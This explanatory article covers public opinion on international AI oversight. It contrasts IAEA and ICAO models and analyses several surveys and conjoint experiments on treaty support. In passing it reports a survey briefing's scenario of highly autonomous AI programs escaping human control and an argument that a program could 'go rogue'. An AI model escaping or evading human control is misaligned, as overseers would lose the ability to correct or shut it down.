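# Public attitudes to AI governance and support for an international oversight regime

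## What nuclear and aviation oversight involve, and how opinion on AI rules is measured

Public attitudes to AI governance are people's views on how strict the rules for artificial intelligence should be and who should have the power to enforce them. In surveys in many countries, majorities support binding rules, which an authority can enforce by law or treaty, unlike companies' voluntary promises. Pollsters have less often studied whether citizens would accept an international body with real powers over AI companies and over their own government, or whether some of them are asking for one.

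A person who answers "support" when an interviewer describes an agency has accepted an idea that someone else brought up, which is different from asking for the agency unprompted. The answer is weak evidence of whether that person would miss the agency if governments never created it.

Proposals and survey questions about AI governance often draw on two existing bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each is central to an international regime, a set of rules agreed between states, usually with a body that monitors whether states follow them. The two work so differently that a person could reasonably support a body like one of them for AI and oppose a body like the other.

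### How the IAEA checks on states

The IAEA grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in 1953. Most of its inspection work comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency verify the promise. The agency calls this verification "safeguards", and in 2024 it applied them in 190 states.

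A state first signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declares its nuclear material and facilities. According to the IAEA's overview of the system, inspectors then compare a plant's books with the state's reports, verify the stock of material, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. Routine inspections cover only certain "strategic points" in a plant, where nuclear material is expected to pass. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection.

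These checks mainly test whether the declaration is true. To look for what a state has left out, the agency needs an Additional Protocol, a further legal document giving inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two. The protocol also covers uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency evaluates what it knows about a state, designs an approach for that state, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion. For 31 states with a full agreement but no protocol in force, it concluded for 2024 only that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use, which leaves open whether anything undeclared exists.

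Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to comply and reports the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. It decides by simple majority, so no single state can block a finding. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for supplied material back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose mandatory sanctions, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

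Politics plays a part before a case reaches the UN Security Council. The Statute does not define non-compliance, and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, points out that the Board, a political body, decides which of the inspectors' reports amount to it. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

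Iran is a current example of how the IAEA can identify and report a breach but relies on other states to enforce compliance. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon followed. The Board did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026, when it voted to do so by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, noted that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, and that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it.

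Not all countries have the same duty to let inspectors in, either. The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to conclude safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*. They voluntarily offer a list of facilities, and the agency picks from it. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular items, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. Copying this arrangement for AI would exempt the leading powers. Most AI systems come from the United States and China, according to a UN panel's report summarised in Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace*. An "IAEA for AI" intended to restrain those two countries would have to do more than the IAEA can do in its own field.

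### How ICAO sets standards and audits governments

ICAO goes back to a conference of more than 50 nations in Chicago in late 1944. The United States wanted open competition in the air, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled the matter, and states have since traded landing rights in bilateral deals. The delegates did agree on technical matters, such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter of November 2026, retells this history to recommend ICAO as a model for AI.

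The agreement, the Chicago Convention, now has 19 annexes of standards. ICAO adopts the standards, and national authorities write them into national rules, certify aircraft, license pilots and act against airlines that break the rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration does this work. ICAO inspectors have no right to enter an aircraft factory and stop production. Other states recognise a country's certificates as long as the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum.

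A state may also depart from a standard. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, Article 38 of the Convention then obliges it to notify ICAO immediately of the "difference" between its own practice and the standard. This duty does not apply to the less strict "recommended practices". *Making SARPs*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, explains that states are expected to conform and to file a difference if they cannot, so the firm obligation is to disclose the departure.

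ICAO inspects governments. It reports that its audit programme examined about 40 states a year in the cycle that ended in 2010, and that every member had to host an audit at least once. It has since moved to continuous monitoring, which relies on an online system and focuses on risk, according to its *USOAP Continuous Monitoring Approach Safety Report*. It still conducts on-site audits. A 12-day audit in South Africa in 2023 examined how well the national aviation authority supervises the industry, the authority's spokesperson said in IOL's *SA undergoes aviation safety audit by UN's ICAO* (2023).

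### Why "like nuclear" and "like aviation" are different demands

Suppose a company in California trains a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems at the time. Under a nuclear-style regime without the great-power exemption, the US government would declare the data centre and the training run to an international agency. Foreign inspectors would check the declaration on site, and a majority of other states could find the United States in breach.

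Under an aviation-style regime, the US government would turn an international standard into American law, and an American regulator would test the company's model. The international body would audit the regulator from time to time, but no foreign inspector would visit the company. If the government disliked a standard, it could formally notify the international body that American rules differ and keep its own rules.

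Under a nuclear-style agency, a government is no longer the final authority on what is happening within its borders. An aviation-style organisation takes away much less, mainly the freedom to write rules without explaining them. Support for one model is weak evidence of support for the other. People who fear a catastrophe may find the ICAO model too weak, while people who are wary of foreign officials may accept common standards but nothing more. The aviation model also appeals less to people who distrust their own government, because it leaves the daily work of oversight to that government.

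### Who has proposed an international body for AI

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" became current in 2023. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than even human-level AI. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they meet safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy them. Models below the threshold would be exempt, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. They suggested that companies could begin voluntarily and individual countries could follow. They also wanted people around the world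 to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to organise this.

Three weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was favourable to an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) presented this as support for a proposal from AI executives. Guterres could not create such an agency himself, because only states can do so.

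The main technical objection to nuclear-style verification of AI is that uranium is scarce and heavy, while software is easy to copy. Regroup Playbook describes such verification as nearly impossible for this reason. The 2023 proposal's partial answer was to track computing power and energy use, since training the largest models takes big data centres that inspectors can find. The objection is much harder to meet once a developer has released a finished model for download.

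Governments made more proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Britain suggested global principles, Türkiye a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to the same newsletter. Finland and Norway led a declaration backed by more than 30 countries. According to the newsletter, the declaration urges states to explore whether a new AI institution is needed. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a digest of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, instead reports that more than 30 political leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency. The two sources are probably describing the same declaration. If so, the newsletter's wording is safer because it specifies what the text asks states to do.

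Some specialists have moved towards the aviation model. The political scientist Robert Trager of Oxford University sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, proposes an international standards body as a realistic option for the near term. According to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, states would write the body's safety standards into their own laws, and the body would certify the states that comply, without sending inspectors into companies. Trager's precedents include ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. When the task force puts a country on its grey or black list, banks do less business there. Certified states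 would likewise trade AI technology only with each other, which could put real market pressure on other states to comply.

### Which AI rules exist in December 2026

The broadest binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of general-purpose models have had documentation and disclosure duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, were due next, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as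 medical devices and toys. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act too demanding and the changes more cosmetic than real, a way for the EU to buy time.

Apart from the White House accord of September 2026, the US rules made specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, as the trade publication The Paypers explained in *New York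 RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027. It makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not regulate, published a preliminary report in July 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that gave every government an equal seat, first met that month in Geneva. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In September the Dialogue's co-chairs recorded that views still differed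 on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes its task as finding "common understandings" on priorities, which is a more modest task than drafting a treaty.

No international body has powers over AI like those of the IAEA. None can require a state to declare its AI projects, send inspectors to a data centre or refer a breach to the Security Council. The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers of any body above the national level, but it enforces only EU law in the EU market. Survey respondents who judge an international AI agency are therefore judging a kind of institution that does not yet exist.

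### How researchers measure opinion on such a body

The method of asking people for their opinion matters a good deal when the institution in question does not exist. A single imaginary proposal, an international agency with the right to inspect AI companies, can illustrate each method.

An ordinary poll asks people directly, "Do you support or oppose an international agency that inspects AI companies?" Such polls are cheap, and pollsters can repeat them every year. But many respondents will never have thought about the issue, and they give up nothing by saying yes. If the pollster asks whether they agree with a statement, some will agree with almost anything.

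A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between options, such as "Should an international agency inspect AI companies, or should each country inspect its own?" Choosing the agency means giving up national inspection. The weakness is that the researcher picks the options, so people who want both kinds of inspection, or neither, cannot express their view.

In an informed survey, respondents get a briefing and arguments on both sides before they state their view. They might read how an international AI oversight agency would work, then an argument for it, that a dangerous model built in one country can harm people everywhere, and an argument against it, that rival states could use inspections to steal secrets. The results show what people think after learning a little about the issue, not what the public thinks today, and they depend on how fairly the researchers wrote the briefing.

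A conjoint experiment presents two proposals side by side and varies their features at random. One treaty might have on-site inspections, heavy fines and China as a member, while the other relies on self-reporting, has no fines and excludes China. Each person chooses one proposal from each of several pairs. Researchers then calculate a marginal mean for each feature, which is the percentage of times people chose a proposal when it had that feature. When respondents must always choose one of the two proposals, a marginal mean of 50% means that the feature made people neither more nor less likely to choose a proposal, on average. If people choose treaties with on-site inspections 57% of the time, inspections make a treaty more appealing on average. This does not mean that 57% of people want a treaty with inspections, because respondents could not reject both treaties.

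A deliberative poll gives a random sample of people the same questionnaire before and after they study balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. If support for an inspection agency rises from 55% to 65% over a weekend, the ten-point increase is the interesting result, especially if support did not change in a comparison group that did not deliberate.

In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot also hears evidence and deliberates, but it ends by agreeing on recommendations. Its members might advise their government to back the inspection agency only if the agency protects trade secrets. This brings out conditions and reasons that questionnaires had not offered. However, the group is small, and the people who accept an invitation to give up several weekends may differ from those who decline. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist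 Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to deal with the pace of AI development.

### Samples and the margin of error

A survey's results also depend on who answers it. Researchers recruit a probability panel at random from the population, for instance by drawing postal addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. If young men make up 10% of adults but 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. People who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could shift the results of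 a survey about AI. Probability panels can also be unrepresentative because many invited people refuse, but the researchers at least know whom they invited.

Published polls usually come with a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, this is about 3.1 percentage points, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. For a subgroup of 250 people, the margin doubles to about 6.2 points. For the change between two separate polls of 1,000, it is about 4.4 points, so a rise in support from 60% to 63% may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens these margins.

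The margin-of-error formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling. Opt-in panels are not drawn at random, so their margins of error assume that weighting has made the sample behave like a random one. On any kind of panel, the margin also excludes errors caused by people who refuse to take part, respondents who click through without reading, and the wording of the question. A poll on "an agency like the IAEA" can have a margin of three points without showing whether respondents knew that the IAEA inspects American plants only where the US government has offered them for inspection.

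## The Maryland surveys on an international AI inspection agency

In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, described an international agency for inspecting AI projects to a sample of American voters. The voters read a briefing, rated an argument for the agency and one against it, and then gave their recommendation. 77% favoured the United States working with other countries on a treaty. This is evidence on whether people want something like an IAEA for AI, but the wording of the last question makes it less direct than it looks.

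### How the researchers ran the survey

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call their method a "policymaking simulation". For each policy, respondents read a short briefing and usually rated arguments on both sides as convincing or unconvincing. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text beforehand, and the researchers revised it in response. They used a readability test to check that someone with a high-school education could follow it.

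The sample consisted of 3,610 registered voters from an opt-in panel, who answered online between 16 and 23 February. The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups and presented the inspection agency proposal to two of them, so about 2,400 people judged it.

The international agency was the last topic in a long questionnaire. Respondents had already given their views on government tests for new AI programs, audits of existing ones, fake images and a new federal AI agency. By then they had practice weighing arguments about AI rules and had spent the whole survey thinking about what AI might do wrong. Half of those who judged the international agency had also just considered a UN inspection agency for autonomous weapons.

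### What the treaty would do

In the briefing on large-scale AI, respondents first read that some experts fear highly autonomous programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider this unrealistic and see no evidence for it. Respondents then read that in a survey of AI experts, more than half saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly even human extinction. The briefing also mentioned hacking and misuse.

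Under the proposed treaty, member states would agree on rules for developing and using large-scale AI. The rules would aim to ensure that human operators can always shut a program down, that it is strongly protected against hackers, and that it does not cause major unintended problems. Members could add rules as the technology changed.

They would also create an international agency to monitor and inspect countries' AI projects for compliance with the rules, and to help fix any problems. Members would have to disclose information about their large-scale programs and agree to inspections. They would press non-members to do the same.

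The proposed agency is much closer to the IAEA than to ICAO, because it would inspect AI projects themselves and not just national regulators. It is stricter than the IAEA in one way, since nothing in the text exempts the great powers. The text is vague about enforcement. Respondents were not told who would decide that a country had broken the rules, what would happen to that country, or whether any government would have a veto. One person could have pictured a technical advisory service and another a strict inspectorate backed by sanctions.

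Respondents read that the proposal followed earlier treaties on dangerous technologies, "such as nuclear and biochemical weapons". The IAEA's name appeared only later, in the Program for Public Consultation's press release, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comparison with biological weapons is also loose, because the treaty banning them had no provisions for international inspectors in 2004, when Kull, Ramsay and colleagues polled Americans about adding some (*Americans on WMD Proliferation*, 2004).

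### The arguments and the result

The full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains one argument on each side. The argument in favour was that in a digitally connected world an AI problem in one country easily becomes a problem for all, and that no country can prevent this alone. Its examples were that hackers could use AI to take down power grids, deepfake campaigns could interfere with other countries' politics, and a powerful program could "go rogue". 85% of respondents found the argument convincing, and 48% very convincing.

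The argument against the agency was that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons, because private businesses develop most of it and can do so almost anywhere. It was also that a global agency would get sweeping authority to enter those businesses and inspect their property, which would violate national sovereignty, and that the agency would surely abuse its power. A majority (58%) found this argument convincing, including 62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats, but only 22% overall found it very convincing.

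In the end 77% were in favour and 23% opposed. Support was 84% among Democrats and 71% among both Republicans and independents. It ranged from 70% in the most Republican congressional districts to 79% in the most Democratic ones.

At least 43% of respondents must have found both arguments convincing, because 85% and 58% add up to 143%. By the same arithmetic, at least a third found the sovereignty objection convincing and still favoured the treaty. They had all read this objection, which also mentioned the difficulty of verifying software, so it is hard to dismiss the 77% as unaware of the possible problems with such an agency.

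Although 77% supported the proposal, only 67% rated its acceptability above 5 out of 10. Roughly one supporter in eight therefore considered it just tolerable or worse, and these people might be the first to change their minds in a real political fight.

### What exactly 77% favoured

Just before the final questions, the researchers restated the proposal in one sentence, saying that the United States is working with other nations on an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Neither this sentence nor the favour-or-oppose question that followed mentioned the agency, the disclosure duty or the inspections. Respondents were therefore judging the inspection agency only if they still had the briefing in mind, and those who had skimmed it were judging an unspecified treaty.

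The press release nevertheless reported that 77% favoured the creation of an agency with authority to inspect. This goes further than the question did.

Respondents also endorsed "actively working" to create a treaty, which commits a country only to negotiating. Governments can negotiate for years and then reject the text, and voters who like the idea of a treaty may change their minds when foreign inspectors arrive at US data centres. None of the Maryland surveys on AI asked whether Americans would accept such inspections.

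Some evidence from weapons control suggests that they might. In March 2004, Kull, Ramsay and colleagues polled 1,311 adults from a probability panel, and a very large majority wanted international inspectors to have the power to examine biological research laboratories in all countries, explicitly including the United States. The US government opposed such inspections because they might endanger American security and commercial interests without reliably catching cheats. An AI company could make the same objection today. Three-quarters of respondents wrongly believed that their government supported the inspections, so they had little reason to pressure it.

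In February 2026, 79% of American adults favoured nuclear arms treaties with Russia that require extensive inspections, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Not many Americans seem to object to weapons inspections. It is less certain whether they would accept inspections of companies whose products people use at work every day.

### A UN agency to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons

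The 2024 survey also covered a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select a target and fire on it without a human decision. Under this treaty, AI could still find and lock onto a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. A UN agency would enforce the ban, and member states would have to disclose how they use AI in weapons and allow agency inspections.

Here the researchers mentioned the UN agency and its inspections again just before the final questions, so respondents had them in mind. In that respect, the result is better evidence about inspections than the earlier 77%, though only for military systems. Support was 81%, with 77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats in favour.

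The researchers put the same proposal and arguments to 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and this time 74% were in favour. As the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records, all four arguments had shifted against the ban:

| Argument | Found it convincing, 2024 | Found it convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For: fully autonomous weapons are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 89% | 81% |
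| For: nobody can know how they will behave in battle, so caution is better | 77% | 74% |
| Against: they are more accurate than humans, and countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage | 54% | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already ban weapons that kill indiscriminately | 60% | 64% |

Three in four respondents supported such a ban, but the US government opposed it at the time and had been developing autonomous weapons since 2023, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

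A fall of seven points is too large to be due to chance. If both samples were random, the margin of error for the change would be about three points. But the researchers also sampled different populations, registered voters in 2024 and all adults in 2025, and recruited them from different panels.

This seems to have mattered. The share of respondents who had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, and from 26% to 46% among independents. Americans are unlikely to have heard less about AI in 2025 than in early 2024, so the later sample probably contained more people who pay little attention to the news. Support for the weapons ban also fell most among independents, from 78% to 63%.

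Support for the domestic proposals on government tests, audits and disclosure of training data moved by no more than two points overall. Democrats and independents became less favourable to these rules too, but Republicans became more favourable by eight to ten points, which offset the decline. Republican support for the weapons ban slipped from 77% to 75%. Republicans may not have warmed to the treaty as they did to domestic regulation because of something specific to it, perhaps the UN's involvement or the military subject.

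The acceptability scores hardly changed either. The share rating the ban above 5 fell from 68% to 66%. The decline is therefore weak evidence that many Americans had changed their minds about autonomous weapons.

### The treaty question again in 2026

The researchers left the treaty on large-scale AI out of the 2025 survey but asked about it again in February 2026, in a national survey of 2,509 adults, with almost the same wording as the final question of 2024. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 77% were again in favour. In May and June 2026 the researchers also surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where support ranged from 70% to 84%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

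These respondents received no briefing on the treaty and no arguments. After a sentence or two introducing AI regulation, they marked "favor" or "oppose" for each of seven proposals. Neither the introduction nor the proposals mentioned an international agency or inspections. The national results of the three surveys were as follows.

| Share in favour | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
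|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Registered voters | Adults | Adults |
| Briefing and arguments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | – | 77% |
| Republicans / Democrats / independents | 71 / 84 / 71% | – | 78 / 82 / 63% |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Republicans / Democrats / independents | 77 / 85 / 78% | 75 / 77 / 63% | 81 / 82 / 66% |

Support for some treaty on large-scale AI is thus a recent finding, but the Maryland result from people who had read about an inspection agency still dates from February 2024, when the briefing introduced ChatGPT as "new". That was before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which may have changed what Americans expect of international inspectors, and before the proposals that governments made at the UN in September 2026.

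People gave the same answer with and without a briefing. The effects of the briefing and the two arguments may have cancelled out. Or most respondents in 2024 may have reacted to the words "international treaty" in the final question, much as respondents did two years later, and the inspection agency may have made little difference to them. The surveys cannot settle this, because opinion may have shifted between 2024 and 2026 and the samples came from different panels. A cleaner test would be to give the briefing to a random half of a single sample.

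The 2026 answers on weapons also seem at odds with another poll. In February 2026, 79% of the Maryland respondents favoured a treaty prohibiting both the development and the use of weapons that fire without a direct human command. In the same month, Morning Consult (2026), polling for a technology think tank, found that 49% of adults supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and another 21% supported deploying them. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because "AI-controlled" could include weapons that need a human command to fire. Still, many people who support a ban on development probably have not considered whether they would also give up the research.

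### The costs that respondents did not hear about

The 2024 briefing on the inspection agency did not cover what the agency would cost, how long inspections might delay new products, or what would happen if the United States complied and its rivals did not. In an earlier part of the survey, on government tests for AI programs, respondents had read that excessive caution would raise prices and hurt innovation, and 51% found that argument convincing, but the researchers did not apply it to the treaty.

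The weapons question came closer, because one of the arguments against the ban was that countries that stayed out of the treaty or violated it would have an advantage over those that obeyed it. A majority found this argument convincing in both years, but large majorities still backed the ban. This is some reason to think that support for the inspection agency would survive a similar warning, although giving up a type of weapon is different from risking the lead in an entire industry. Pollsters asked Americans about the race with China more directly in the autumn of 2026.

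Support can shrink a lot when people are offered an alternative. In May 2026, pollsters working for Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. The voters split 51% to 49%, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, although 78% of Republicans in the Maryland survey three months earlier had favoured working on a treaty. Someone can consistently hold both views, for example by wanting American rules now and a treaty later. But many people seem to want a treaty less than they want their own country to decide.

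### Who answered

All the Maryland surveys on AI used opt-in panels. Pew Research Center (2023) compared several online samples with government statistics on matters such as health, voting and family life, and found that the opt-in samples had twice the average error of the probability panels. The polling firm Langer Research Associates (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that weighting does not reliably correct this error. It also cited evidence that inattentive answers are more common in opt-in panels.

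Some people in online panels answer at random or lie about who they are to collect the reward, and Pew Research Center's *PLUS* (2020), a newsletter on survey methods, reported that they tend to "approve" of everything. When the options are "favor" and "oppose", they would inflate support for every proposal in a list. Support for the seven AI proposals of February 2026 fell within a suspiciously narrow range, from 74% to 86%.

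The Maryland researchers did screen for such people in 2025 and 2026. They asked, for instance, whether respondents had won an Olympic gold medal or obtained a licence to operate a submarine in the past week. They also removed anyone who rushed through the survey or gave the same answer to question after question. The 2024 results show that most respondents were not just agreeing with whatever they read, since 85% found the case for the inspection agency convincing but only 40% were persuaded by one of the arguments against labelling deepfakes.

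The response rate among invited panel members was 7.9% in 2025 and 7.6% in February 2026. Rates this low leave room for self-selection, though they do not prove that the results are wrong. The 2025 survey took about 20 minutes, and its welcome page introduced the topic as policies to address "concerns" about AI. People without such concerns may have been more likely to close the page.

The samples would have to overstate support for a treaty by 27 points for true support to fall below half, and nothing in the evidence on opt-in panels suggests an error that large. Smaller differences are much less reliable, so it would be unwise to conclude that Republicans became more supportive of a treaty between 2024 and 2026, when their measured support rose from 71% to 78%, or that independents turned against it.

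## Experiments on national and international AI rules in seven and six countries

The Maryland researchers surveyed only Americans and did not make them choose between a treaty and national rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between proposals for national and international rules. On average, respondents slightly preferred international rules, but Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

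### The proposals that people compared

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists in Gothenburg and Stockholm, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They recruited at least 2,000 adults per country from the online panels of the survey company Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features, and each feature had two versions:

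| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level at which it would regulate AI | national | international |

An introduction explained that each country sets national rules for itself, while many countries agree on international ones. Respondents then compared nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a few lines on the hopes and worries in that area. For warfare, the hope was a battlefield advantage, and the worries were about human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

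In one example, the first proposal was a national safety regulation developed by government, and the second was an international regulation developed by technology firms to promote innovation. Someone who wants both safety and international rules has to decide which matters more. People answering an ordinary poll don't have to make that choice, because each question covers one thing at a time.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The other two preferences, for government over firms and for international over national rules, were weaker, at about 3 points each.

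The experiment's regression results also give estimates of how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals over a random alternative. International safety rules developed by governments come first, at 59%. The same rules at the national level get 56%, while international rules that governments develop to promote innovation get only 47%. People would therefore quite readily accept national rules instead of international ones if the national rules focused on safety rather than innovation.

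The ratings differed even less than the choices. Making a proposal international raised its average rating by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. The least popular combination, national rules developed by firms to promote innovation, still scored about 4.5, above the neutral midpoint of 4. Respondents seem to have mildly liked almost anything the survey called regulation, and although they chose national rules less often, few can have strongly objected to them.

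### What a gap of 3 or 12 points means

The gaps understate people's preferences because the two proposals in many pairs did not differ on the feature being measured. If both proposals are international, for example, respondents choose one and reject the other whatever they think of international rules. Such pairs pull the marginal mean, the percentage of times people choose proposals with a given feature, towards 50%.

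Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey software never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each could be paired with seven others, three at the same level (national or international) and four at the other level. The two proposals therefore had the same level in about 43% of the tasks (3/7) and different levels in about 57%. The same percentages apply to the other two features.

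Call a task in which the proposals differ on a feature a contest, and let w be the share of contests that one version of the feature wins. Then:

marginal mean = 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × w

The marginal mean was 56.3% for safety and 51.5% for international rules. Subtracting 21.5 from each and dividing by 0.57 gives a w of about 61% for safety and about 53% for international rules. So people chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal about 61 times in 100, and an international proposal over a national one about 53 times in 100.

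The sociologist Flavien Ganter (2021) worked out the general problem in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objecting that the usual conjoint estimate mixes people's preferences with effects of how researchers put the pairs together. A proof in the article's supplement counts pairs with a shared feature as exactly 50%, as in the calculation above. Even if every respondent had picked safety every time, the gap in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could not have exceeded 57 points. Relative to that maximum, a 12-point gap indicates a substantial preference, and a 3-point gap still indicates a small one.

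Careless answers also shrink the gaps. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies and showed respondents the same pair twice, moments apart. People picked the same option only about 75% of the time. If everyone errs equally often on every task, roughly 15% of choices do not match the person's real preference (0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.75). Lundgren and Tallberg did not measure this rate in their survey, but if it was similar, the corrected shares would be about 65% for safety and 54% for international rules. Clayton and colleagues warn that such corrections can also weaken or reverse a result when errors are more common for some options.

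The seven-country data show signs of inattention. In an attention check, the survey told people to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39% failed to do so. Respondents also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. The order of the two columns on the screen thus influenced people more than whether the rules would be national or international, which shows that many respondents gave little weight to the level of the rules. This inattention does not bias the results, because international proposals came first as often as national ones, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

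The preference for international rules also grew during the survey. It was almost 3 points stronger in the third subject area a respondent saw than in the first, whichever area came third. The preference for safety did not change noticeably. Respondents may have warmed to international rules after reading about AI for several minutes, or they may have tired and begun to rely on a rule of thumb.

### Why 53% of contests is not 53% of people

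International rules could win most contests even if most people don't prefer them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the average effect in a conjoint experiment can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because a few people with strong views can outweigh many with weak ones.

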